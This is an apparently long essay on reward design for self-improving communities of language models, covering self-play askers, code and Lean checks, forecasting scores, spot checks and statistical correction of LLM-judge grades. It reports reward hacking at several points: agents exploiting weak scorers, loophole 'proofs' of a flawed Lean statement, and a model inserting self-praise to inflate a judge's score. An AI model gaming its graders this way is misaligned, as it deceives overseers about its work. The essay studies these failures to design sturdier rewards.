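Using uncertainty as a substitute makes sense because GRPO needs rewards that differ. If a share s of the answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(s(1 − s)), which is largest when half the answers earn 1. Chu and colleagues cite a proof that the expected improvement from training on a task has a lower bound that depends on the variance of the task's rewards.

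But this improvement in the reward doesn't necessarily mean the model is more skilled. With majority labels, training on coin tosses would only teach the model to say "heads" every time.

The reverse case matters more for a community. If every member gives the same wrong answer, "24", to the original clock question, R-Zero's asker earns nothing because there is no uncertainty. Yet the members could learn a lot from being told the right answer. Rewarding split votes therefore leads the asker away from the mistakes that all the members share.

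A well-posed question may still teach the wrong skill. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that use tools to examine images, objects that R-Zero's formula measures how uncertain the answerer is, but not whether the problem needs a tool or would make the model better at using one.

Zhao and colleagues define learnability as the expected improvement from training on a task, but their formula estimates that improvement from the success rate. It therefore works only as well as the checks that keep out lucky guesses. A model asked to guess a random digit would be right about once in ten attempts, so the question would earn a reward of 0.9 even though training couldn't improve the model's guesses.

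### How much the asker's training helped

All three data-free systems that reward intermediate difficulty improved their models. Absolute Zero started with a single program that returns its input. The model then wrote tasks of three kinds: predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, from 40.2% to 50.4% on tests of code and mathematics. The new score was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on problems people had selected.

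Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose by 15.2 points, although all the training tasks were about code. Larger models also gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 points with 14 billion.

These gains come from training the asker and the answerer together. Each team also ran a version without the asker's reward to see what that reward adds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

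| Model and test | Before training | Asker not rewarded | Asker rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7B, code and mathematics | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, 4B, mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, 8B, mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Self-Questioning, 3B, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-Questioning, 3B, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Self-Questioning, 3B, programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |

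The asker's reward accounts for between about a tenth of the gain (in multiplication) and about two-thirds (in programming and for R-Zero's smaller model). The effect may be small in Absolute Zero because the asker and the answerer share parameters, so the asker changes as the answerer learns, even without a reward of its own. R-Zero uses separate models, so its unrewarded asker stays the same.

The results in Self-Questioning Language Models warrant some caution. Rewarding the model only for correct formatting raised its score on linear equations to 55.3%, so most of the gain on that test may not reflect better algebra. On multiplication, the score with the same reward reached only 82.6%. The benefit of training the asker also depended on how often it was updated. Updating it every five steps worked well on all three tests, but every ten steps gave a lower programming score than never updating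 it.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues also had a model write 6,400 arithmetic questions before training began, telling it to cover a wide range of difficulty. These questions were noticeably less varied than the ones the asker wrote during training, and the answerer learned less from them. Telling a model to write varied questions therefore doesn't seem to be enough.

### Harder questions, worse labels

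When an asker learns to write harder questions, the answers become harder to mark. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the key. The majority answers that served as labels were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, since one fixed version of the answerer got 59% of the first set right and 47% of the third.

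The model's own performance eventually fell too. The table shows the average mathematics score after each round of training.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

The largest model's score after three rounds is slightly lower than the 49.9 in Huang and colleagues' main results, but the gain is large either way. All three models were well above their starting points after four rounds. Larger models peaked later, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that size delays the decline without preventing it. Worsening labels are a likely cause of the decline, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes in the questions.

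An example in Self-Questioning Language Models shows how a harder question can produce a wrong answer. The asker began with 563 + 247 − 189, which the answerer solved correctly. By step 20, the asker had written 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The answerer rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and gave 235, but the correct result is about 235.69. If most of the attempts round down too, the majority reward reinforces the mistake.

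Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues report the best accuracy reached within 100 steps, so a later decline would not appear in their results. There is less reason to expect such a decline with Absolute Zero, because running a program gives the right output however hard the program is. On tests similar to the training tasks, its 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps, while its 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off.

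### Keeping out bad questions

Rewarding difficulty alone can also make the questions absurd. In Language Self-Play, Kuba and colleagues gave the asker the negative of the answerer's average reward. This has the same effect as J-Zero's formula without the penalties, because subtracting the group average removes the constant 1. After 500 steps, the asker asked, for example, how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 steps, it asked for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

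Kuba and colleagues responded by adding a quality score of up to seven points to both players' rewards. A fixed copy of the original model gives two of the points for a clear task and clear instructions, and the other five for the answer. The score made little difference at first. Models trained from the original version beat it in 40.1% of comparisons without the score and 40.6% with it, while a model trained on existing data reached 40.9%. (The original model would beat itself about a third of the time, because ties count separately.)

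The score mattered more when Kuba and colleagues continued training the model that had been trained on existing data. Its win rate fell from 40.9% to 40.0% without the score and rose to 43.1% with it.

R-Zero's safeguards also improved its results. Removing the repetition penalty lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score from 49.07 to 45.76. Removing the filter on agreement lowered that score to 47.35 and the average on general reasoning tests from 31.15 to 26.69, close to the untrained model's 26.34.

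In some settings, safeguards may matter more than the exact reward formula. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, trained a model to write formal specifications and then programs that a verifier could prove correct. Yang considered three rewards for the asker: one that peaks when half of the attempts succeed, one that strongly favours low success rates, and one that is given only if exactly one attempt succeeds, the mirror image of Fleuret's rule. Under any of the three, the asker could stop producing valid specifications if there were no safeguards.

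To remedy this, Yang first trained the model on its own valid outputs, and added a specification to the pool only if it was new and at least one solution passed the verifier. The evidence comes from single runs with one 3-billion-parameter model.

### Is the question worth answering?

Under these formulas, a question's reward doesn't depend on whether it is worth answering. Suppose half of the attempts at the clock question succeed, and so do half of the attempts to count the vowels in the names of the first thirty Roman emperors. Each formula gives both questions the same reward, even though the clock question teaches something about relative motion and counting the vowels is just tedious.

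The question of why the Roman Republic fell does even worse. It can't be an Absolute Zero task, because no program outputs the answer. In R-Zero, ten essays would count as ten different answers, so the asker would earn 0.2 and the filter would discard the question. In J-Zero, the asker would earn less for the question as the answerer's essays improved, even if historians still had plenty to learn about the subject.

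The questions stay sensible mostly because of factors outside the formulas. Fleuret acknowledges that nothing in the bird experiment pushes the new puzzles towards any particular property. Their consistency comes from the original puzzles, which stay in the training data, and from the models' built-in tendencies. J-Zero prompts the asker to write a request that "a real user might ask", and to draw on tasks such as writing, planning and giving advice. People chose the subject matter here, and the reward only adjusted the difficulty.

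Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues say their system has no safeguard to ensure that questions are reasonable, safe, relevant or interesting, and suggest having a language model filter or score them. This could remove nonsense, but the asker's reward would then depend on a rater and be subject to the errors that raters share. A rater that can't pick out the more promising research proposal probably can't pick out the more important question either.

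The community could also measure learnability directly, by training a copy of the answerer on a batch of questions and testing whether it improves at other tasks. Questions about coin tosses would earn nothing, and questions about counting vowels would earn little unless they improved other skills. This would take far more compute than counting votes. Someone would also have to choose the tests, and that choice would largely determine which questions the community treated as worth asking.

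## Checks that come from neither a model nor a person

Some tests need neither a model nor a person to mark them. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected output, a proof checker can check each step of a proof, and a forecast either comes true or doesn't. A rater's opinion can't change any of these results. But each check covers only part of what makes an answer good, and somebody still has to write the test, state the theorem or word the forecast.

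### Running code

Suppose A asks B for a program that counts how often the hands of a clock overlap in 24 hours. Running the program shows what number it returns, but not whether that number answers A's question. A program that counts both the starting and ending midnights returns 23. If A made the same mistake when writing the expected output, the check would reward 23 and reject the correct answer, 22.

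*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical software, guards against some of these faults. Its automatic check must return 0 in the starting state and 1 in a reference finished state. This rules out a check that rewards a model for doing nothing, but the check could still test the wrong thing. For a task like "delete the old emails", a check that only counted the remaining emails would also pass a model that deleted the same number of new ones. A second stage therefore looks for mismatches between the check and the instruction.

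*Veritas* (2026), which generates checks automatically, reports that even the official checks that come with benchmarks can be wrong. One of its safeguards deletes part of a check to see whether the verdict on any trial answer changes. If no verdict changes, the trial answers never tested that part. People also review every trial answer whose verdict contradicts its intended label.

Even a correct check grades a program only on the inputs in the tests, and Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues point out that it does not measure whether the code will be easy to maintain.

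### A forum with a public scorer

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a forum where AI agents submit solutions to open mathematical problems and code scores them. Agents can see one another's best work and discuss it. The scoring programs are public, so agents can test their ideas before submitting them. By May 2026, the agents had set records on 11 problems.

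One problem is to find the largest number of spheres in 11 dimensions that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. If every sphere has a radius of 1, each outer centre is 2 units from the central sphere's centre, and any two outer centres must be at least 2 units apart. The scorer adds up the shortfalls, so a pair 1.9 units apart adds 0.1, and a total of zero means the arrangement is valid.

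The previous record was 593 spheres. The agents' best attempt at 594 had a total overlap of 0.156 for a long time, until one agent found a different arrangement that scored 0.0119. Others refined it until the overlaps were almost too small to measure. One agent then noticed that certain numbers describing the arrangement were close to integers and rounded them to those integers, which brought the total to zero. Bianchi and colleagues later had agents extend the approach to 604 spheres.

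The scorer at first used ordinary computer arithmetic, which wasn't precise enough to distinguish a valid arrangement from a nearly valid one, so the researchers increased the precision to 80 digits. They often had to strengthen the checks on other problems too, because the agents were "optimizing aggressively against the scoring function".

The forum doesn't train its members, and its scorer gives no credit for helpful posts. Yet Bianchi and colleagues attribute the largest gains to agents building on one another's work. A community that used this score as its only reward would give nothing to a member whose explanation helped another set a record.

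### Checking a proof

In mathematics, the usual automatic check is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Lean's compiler, which *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls "the supreme verifier", certifies that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. People still have to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains.

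This went badly wrong in a public collection of formal statements that included the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. In a January 2026 discussion titled *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), two Lean users "solved" the formal version in a few lines without doing any fluid mechanics.

The formal statement was meant to say that either every case of the problem has a smooth solution that lasts forever, or at least one case breaks down. Tomas Skrivan and Mirek Olšák disproved both halves:

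- **Lasting forever.** The definition stored a solution's duration as an ordinary real number, then required it to equal infinity. No real number does, so no solution could qualify.
- **Breaking down.** A solution broke down only if no other solution lasted longer. But the definition allowed a solution to cover an empty region of space, where every equation holds trivially, so a longer one always existed.

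Lean accepted both proofs because they were valid. A community that rewarded only Lean's approval would have rewarded both in full, and one participant remarked that reinforcement learning should be expected to find such loopholes. A large community could also produce thousands of minor theorems that attract little attention. Another participant, Jason Rute, worried more about such theorems than about famous problems, where experts would scrutinise any claimed solution.

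A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting or whether anyone can learn from the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used AI models to get a Lean-verified result on a related set of equations. He described the first proof a model produced as "the most horrendous I have ever read".

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a group of AI agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a smooth outside force can make a fluid at rest develop infinite speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and sent 2.7 million messages. The proof took about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more to translate it into Lean and verify it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that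 anyone can repeat the check without trusting the company, because the Lean code is public.

Much less is public about how the useful ideas were chosen from all those messages. OpenAI's account includes several decisions:

1. Researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that fluids always behave well and others for a proof that they don't.
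2. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
3. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the "most useful insights" from each group for new prompts.

The announcement doesn't say what made an insight useful, or how agents within a group decided which messages to build on. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between the groups, which researcher Dan Roberts compared to a bumblebee cross-pollinating. People and models therefore made at least some of the choices along the way. In OpenAI's account, Lean verified the proof after the agents had found it.

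If Lean gave a training reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 for everything else, almost all of the agents' work would have earned 0. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn 0. A community working on a problem this hard would need another reward for partial progress, or easier theorems to prove on the way. OpenAI was still training the model during the project and switched to a newer version partway through, but it didn't say in the announcement whether it used the agents' messages as training data.

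The Lean check also doesn't settle who deserves credit. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on methods developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

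### Waiting for events

Forecasts extend outside checks beyond code and mathematics. Suppose D forecasts that a bill will pass by July with probability f. The community can record the outcome o as 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't, and pay

1 − (f − o)²

If D believes the bill has a 70% chance of passing and says so, it earns 0.91 if the bill passes and 0.51 if it doesn't, for an expected reward of 0.79. If D claims to be certain the bill will pass, its expected reward is only 0.70. D therefore gets the highest expected reward by reporting what it believes, and unlike in peer prediction, the other members' answers don't affect the reward.

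An event's outcome can be used to score the forecast probability, but not the reasoning behind it. One outcome is also weak evidence, since events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should still fail to happen 30% of the time. The model gets the reward only after the outcome is known, and it may have changed by then. If members can influence the event, they can also earn the reward by making their forecasts come true.

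Even when an event has a date, people can disagree about whether it happened. Participants in Freeman's discussion debated a $10,000 bet on whether someone would "upload" a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem to a preprint site in 2025, and they couldn't agree on whether a paper that the site rejected would count. The Rome question may have no event that could settle it.

### Turning an essay into a guessing game

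Open-ended work has no answer key, but a community can build a game around it that has one. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method. The system hides a fact, has models do the ordinary task under conditions that depend on that fact, and asks other models to work out the fact from the results. Because the system chose the fact, it can mark their guesses exactly.

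SpyRL resembles a party game. For example, five players might each summarise a chapter on the fall of the Roman Republic, but one of them, the spy, gets a copy with a fifth of the text hidden. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is. A correct vote earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0.

The summaries earn rewards according to the votes against them. If the spy gets s votes, civilian j gets vⱼ and the four civilians get v̄ on average, the rewards are

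spy: −β(s − v̄)

civilian j: (β/4)(s − v̄) − λ(vⱼ − v̄)

where β and λ set the strength of the two parts. With both set to 1, suppose the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets two. The average for civilians is 0.5, so the spy earns −2.5, the suspected civilian earns −0.875 and the other three earn 1.125 each. The total is zero.

Only the voters' reward is verifiable in SpyRL. The writers' reward still comes from other models' opinions, and Wang and colleagues label it "non-verifiable" in their description of the algorithm. This is still an improvement on Multi-Agent Evolve and CoMAS, whose raters could earn their full reward just by using the right format. SpyRL's voters have to correctly identify who lacked information, though they don't have to be right about whose summary is best.

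Votes and quality seem to be related. Over 100 games in each of two tasks, GPT-4o, an outside judge, gave lower rankings to the summaries and stories that received more votes. Part of this connection comes from the instructions, in which people supplied some of the standard of quality. The printed prompt for stories tells voters to look for shallow meaning, weak storytelling and low creativity.

The trained models wrote much better by most measures. The table shows how often judges preferred SpyRL's stories. The human judges were ten PhD students, who ranked responses to 400 prompts without knowing which model had written each one.

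| SpyRL compared with | Judge | WritingPrompts | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | people | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| R-Zero | people | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Absolute Zero | people | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Training on Qwen3.5-27B's ratings | GPT-4o | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Training on GPT-4o's ratings | GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.2% |

R-Zero and Absolute Zero are weak opponents because their rewards suit questions with definite answers. The last row is a harder comparison, and SpyRL roughly ties even though the judge model also trained its opponent. On summaries, GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original about three-quarters of the time. SpyRL also raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven reasoning tests from 41.4% to 50.4%.

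These gains depend on alternating between training the voters and training the writers. Wang and colleagues normally hold one group fixed while training the other. When they trained both at once, the score on MATH-500 fell from 68.2% to 53.1%, because poor votes gave the writers bad rewards, and worse writing then gave the voters poorer examples. When they never trained the voters, the score levelled off at about 72%, compared with 79.5% for the full method.

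The game could also reward bad habits. A spy does well by inventing a convincing replacement for the missing text, much as C invented a quotation about Rome. A civilian can avoid suspicion by including details from every page, whether or not they matter. If the chapter is wrong, the best-informed players will repeat its mistakes.

### Self-praise and a partial check

Another way to extend outside checks is to combine them with a model's ratings. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) did this for a model that predicts how a computer will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. An LLM judge scores each prediction from 5 to 25. On some of the data, a program also gives 25 if the prediction passes a test and 0 if it fails. The two scores count in a ratio of 9 to 1.

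The Qwen team added safeguards because the model had learned to insert phrases praising its own work, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". These phrases raised the judge's score without making the prediction more accurate.

Suppose an accurate prediction gets 15 from the judge and passes the test. Its reward is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 16. An inaccurate prediction that also gets 15 but fails the test has a reward of only 13.5. If self-praise raises the judge's score for the inaccurate prediction to 17, its reward is 15.3, still less than the accurate prediction's 16. But if self-praise raises the score to 20, the reward is 18, and the inaccurate prediction is rewarded more. In general, the test can offset up to about 2.8 points of undeserved praise.

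The protection is weaker where no test exists, or where the predictions in a group all pass or all fail. In the last two cases, the test adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect which predictions a method like GRPO reinforces.

Two other safeguards apply to the judge. It sees only the prediction and not the reasoning before it, so praise in the reasoning can't affect the score. It is also told to require an exact match wherever the output is predictable, and self-praise there earns nothing. The test controls only a small share of the reward, so these safeguards may matter as much as the test.

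The team also tried asking a judge whether a prediction could have come from a real computer. This reward barely worked, because when a prediction was almost identical to the real output, the judge's choice carried no useful information. SpyRL could have the same problem if its spies became so good at filling gaps that their summaries matched the civilians'.

### Can a loop outgrow its test?

Iacob and colleagues argue that a self-improving system "can only get as good as the test that scores it". Their argument extends the limit set by a fixed rater to any loop that keeps only candidates that score higher on a fixed test. In their experiments with a fixed evaluation, the search stalled when every candidate looked about equally good.

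The argument is right about selection but too strong about ability. Training on one kind of test can improve skills that the test doesn't measure, as when Absolute Zero's coding tasks made a model better at mathematics. But the loop can't keep those other skills from getting worse. After SpyRL trained a model on mathematics, GPT-4o chose the trained model's stories over the untrained model's only 40.9% of the time. Some tests also become limits sooner than others. Agents can quickly exhaust a fixed exam, whereas an agent that fits 594 spheres can try for 595, and Lean can check proofs far harder than any that exist today.

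Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine improves AI agents by letting them edit their own code, and it also improves the evaluators that score them. The evaluators stay fixed between checkpoints so that scores remain comparable. At each checkpoint, new evaluators are tested against the current one on a fixed set of examples with known answers. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores, because keeping them would leave the ranking almost unchanged.

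New evaluators can also learn from their predecessors' mistakes. The original reviewer of scientific papers accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The next reviewer therefore earned a reward for rejecting AI-written papers that the original had accepted, while the fixed examples kept it from rejecting everything.

Four model reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers by a writer from this system, compared with 21.8% for a writer trained with a fixed evaluator and similar resources. One of the four reviewers came from the system, but the writer also did better with the other three. The gains on mathematical proofs were smaller. The best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, but earned full marks on fewer problems (48.3% compared with 55.0%).

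A community can renew its tests, but it needs something fixed, such as a set of known examples, to show that the new test is better than the old one. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the evaluation to what the known examples can measure. They hope to add richer goals and keep the examples only as a safeguard. For essays on the fall of the Roman Republic, those examples would have to come from historians.

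## Human spot checks on what the models say

Historians can't read every essay in a busy community, but they could grade a few hundred. Each grade would be a trusted label, meaning a grade from outside the community that the designer treats as close to the truth. A spot check compares a randomly chosen rating or answer with a trusted label. Designers can use spot checks to give raters a reason to be accurate and to measure how far off the community's grades are.

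### When care pays

Suppose E can grade an essay carefully, by checking its claims, or carelessly, by glancing at it. A careful grade matches the historian's 80% of the time and a careless one 50%. Care costs E 0.3 units of reward. The designer checks a share p of the grades, pays 10 for each checked grade that matches, and pays a flat amount W for each unchecked grade. E's average reward is

careful: 8p + (1 − p)W − 0.3

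careless: 5p + (1 − p)W

The flat payments cancel, so care is worth its cost when 3p is greater than 0.3. The designer therefore has to check more than 10% of the grades. In general, the threshold is the cost of care divided by the extra reward for care on a checked grade.

The other raters' behaviour doesn't affect either line, so care is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. Peer prediction offers a weaker guarantee, because honesty is the best choice only if enough other members are honest.

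The threshold rises if careless grading is fairly accurate. If E could match the historian 75% of the time by judging an essay's tone, the designer would have to check 60% of the grades. Gao and colleagues point out that if an easy-to-judge cue matched quality perfectly, no amount of checking would make careful grading worth the effort, and no designer would want E to grade carefully.

### Adding peer prediction can require more checks

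Gao and colleagues proved that, if one condition holds, paying for unchecked grades with a peer-prediction rule requires at least as many checks as paying a flat amount for them, even though the peer-prediction rule also uses information from other raters' grades.

The condition is that, if there were no checks and careful rating took no effort, there would be an equilibrium in which every rater reports the same easily observed cue, such as an essay's length, and it would pay every rater at least as well as honesty does. The theorem then compares the share of checks that makes honesty the best equilibrium for everyone under the hybrid with the share that makes honesty dominant under the flat payment.

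To make honesty the best equilibrium, the checks must do one of two things:

- **Break up the cheap equilibrium.** A single rater must gain by taking care while the others keep reporting the cue. Its peer reward can't rise when it does this, and usually falls, because the cue was already its best reply to the others.
- **Make the cheap equilibrium pay less than honesty.** All the raters switch together, but by assumption their honest grades earn no more peer reward than the cue did.

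Either way, the threshold satisfies

p × (gain from care on a checked grade) = cost of care + (1 − p) × (peer reward lost)

With a flat payment the last term is zero, so the threshold is as low as it can be.

Suppose the hybrid pays 10 whenever an unchecked grade matches another rater's. Raters who follow the cue always match, while careful raters with independent errors match 68% of the time. If all raters switch from following the cue to grading carefully, each loses 3.2 per unchecked grade, so honesty becomes the better equilibrium only when the designer checks at least 56% of the grades. Breaking up the cue-following equilibrium would require checking 66%, if the cue is unrelated to quality. Reducing the peer payment from 10 to 1 lowers the 56% requirement to 19%, but only removing the peer payment returns it to 10%.

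Gao and colleagues found that every universal peer-prediction rule they knew of met the condition when there is a low-effort cue whose values are all equally common. They left out Miller and colleagues' rule and Prelec's, which needs an unlimited number of respondents. They also report that a version with flat payments worked well over three years of student grading in a large class.

### How many checks is agreement worth?

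*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It scores a peer-prediction rule by the share of tasks that spot checking alone would have to cover to motivate raters equally well. A score of 0 means the rule is no better than paying at random, and a score of 1 means it is as good as checking every task.

They simulated 50 raters and 500 four-choice tasks, using error rates from a real crowdsourcing dataset. When the raters made 60% of full effort, paying them for simple agreement worked better than checking 60% of the tasks. Correlated agreement, which subtracts matches between answers to different questions, worked slightly less well than checking 50%. At low effort no rule helped much, because comparing a rater with careless peers mostly adds noise.

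These results depend on what careless raters do. In the simulation they guess at random and agree only by chance, so agreement is evidence of effort. In Gao and colleagues' model, careless raters all see the same cue and always agree. Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem's condition amounts to assuming that peer prediction is equivalent to zero spot checks.

Xu and colleagues also object that Gao and colleagues hold the payment for a checked match fixed. In E's case, raising it from 10 to 100 would lower the threshold from 10% to 1%. But Xu and colleagues accept that cues that take little effort to judge are a serious problem in practice. Their example is people who label language models' answers and find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

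Language models fall between the two assumptions. Kim and colleagues found that they share more wrong answers than chance would produce, but far from all of them. Agreement between models is therefore worth some checks, but probably fewer than the simulation suggests.

Xu and colleagues also estimate a rule's worth without trusted labels, by adding random errors to a rater's reports and measuring how far the rater's score falls. A community could run this test with few resources. The test would show whether the rule penalises random carelessness, but not whether it penalises a mistake that all the raters share.

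### Checking rare grades more often

A careless rater can also do well by always giving the most common grade. Suppose 80% of essays are good, and the historian and the careful raters each judge an essay correctly 90% of the time. A careful grade then matches the historian's 82% of the time, while grading every essay "good" matches 74% of the time. With a difference of only eight points, if the reward for a match is worth 25 times the effort of grading carefully, the designer has to check half of the grades to make that effort worthwhile.

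*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) reduces this burden by making the chance of a check depend on the grade. Unchecked grades earn nothing. With the numbers above, the designer checks 29% of "bad" grades but only 10% of "good" ones, so a rater that always says "good" rarely has a chance to earn anything. Always saying "bad" earns the same low reward, because those grades are checked more often but rarely match the check.

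With three raters per essay, the historian has to grade 18% of the essays instead of 50%. With ten raters, the share rises to just under a quarter, because at least one "bad" rating is more likely.

The best scheme sometimes ignores a label that is already available. If the historian has graded an essay because C called it bad, the designer should still compare D's "good" with that label only about a third of the time. Always using the label would make guessing "good" more rewarding, so the designer would need more checks. Zarkoob and colleagues assume there are only two grades and the designer knows how common each is. If the two grades are equally common, the method saves no checks.

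### What care costs a model

Being careful lowers a model's reward only if the reward penalises long reasoning. Without such a penalty, the formula implies that checking even a tiny share of what the models say is enough for care to increase a model's reward.

But the formula describes a rater that expects checks and adjusts its behaviour in advance. Training instead changes a model through the rewards it has actually received. If nobody checks an essay, E gets the same flat reward for every grade it samples, so it learns nothing from that essay.

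For a trained rater, the number of checks therefore matters more than the share of essays checked. A hundred checked essays provide the same training signal whether the community wrote a thousand essays or a million. One label can also score more grades than it does with students. If E samples 16 grades for the same essay, the historian's single grade can score all of them. Training experiments are needed to find out how many labels keep a whole community on course.

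Raising the reward for matching the historian doesn't help either if that is E's only reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 10 and 100 produce the same advantages. The size matters only relative to another term in the total reward, such as a length penalty.

A model's closest equivalent to laziness is a shortcut it already uses. If nearly all of E's sampled grades follow an essay's tone, training has few careful grades to reinforce, and larger rewards won't create them. Spot checks also train E to predict the historian's grade, so if the historian overlooks C's made-up quotation, E learns to overlook it too.

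### Measuring the raters' error

Human labels can also correct a measurement without changing the raters at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Applied to a community, their estimate is

average AI grade + average of (human grade − AI grade) on a random sample

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

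Suppose AI raters approve 80% of 10,000 answers, and a person checks a random sample of 200. In that sample, the raters approved 164 answers and the person approved 140. The person rejected 29 answers that the raters had approved and approved 5 that they had rejected. The raters' approval rate in the sample was therefore too high by 24/200, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 80% − 12% = 68%.

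The standard error, which measures the typical error due to chance in sampling, is

√(σ²/n + τ²/N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap between human and AI grades, n is the number of checks, τ is the standard deviation of the AI grades, and N is the number of answers that only the AI raters graded. In the example σ is about 0.4, so the standard error is about 2.8 points and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 62% to 74%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 checks, so a million more AI grades would hardly narrow the interval.

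The correction works even when the raters are badly biased. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests a feature that makes a model write more plainly. Plain answers are shorter, and the LLM judge gives long answers higher scores, so its scores show no benefit. The student then grades 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version produced them, and the corrected estimate shows that the feature helps.

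### How many human labels the AI grades save

The 200 human grades alone would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points. Matching the corrected estimate's precision with human grades alone would take about 265, so the 10,000 AI grades save about 65 human grades.

If the AI grades are poor enough, the plain correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this by adapting the method to the quality of the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes this as a weight λ on the AI grades, and the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67, which makes the estimate from 200 human checks about as precise as one from 295 human checks alone.

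The better the model's predictions, the fewer labels are needed. In tests on scientific data, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled galaxy images with predictions, instead of 449 without them, to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. In a study of gene expression, they needed 764 labels instead of 900.

Using human labels to correct model ratings saves less labelling when the models in a community are about equally capable. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that, for answers scored right or wrong, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. In a community of equally capable models, 200 human labels combined with model ratings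 would at best give as precise an estimate as 400 human labels alone.

Human labels are still needed even when a judge model agrees closely with human graders. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still overrate or underrate a model by as much as 15 points. It can even rank models in reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, for a true score of 85, and model B gets the same 80 plus fifteen more, for a true score of 95. The judge gives A a 95, because it counts their 15 shared wrong answers as correct, and gives B only an 85. The gap between the judge's score and the true score for one member may therefore not apply to another, so comparing members fairly requires checks on each of them.

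### Correcting an average doesn't correct a reward

The estimate of 68% shows that the raters are too generous, but it doesn't identify the answers they misjudged. The person found 34 wrong grades among 200 answers. If the rest are similar, about 1,700 of the 10,000 grades are wrong.

Subtracting 12 points from every grade wouldn't change the training, because GRPO already subtracts the group's average. If E rated "22" below "24", training would push B away from the right answer exactly as before.

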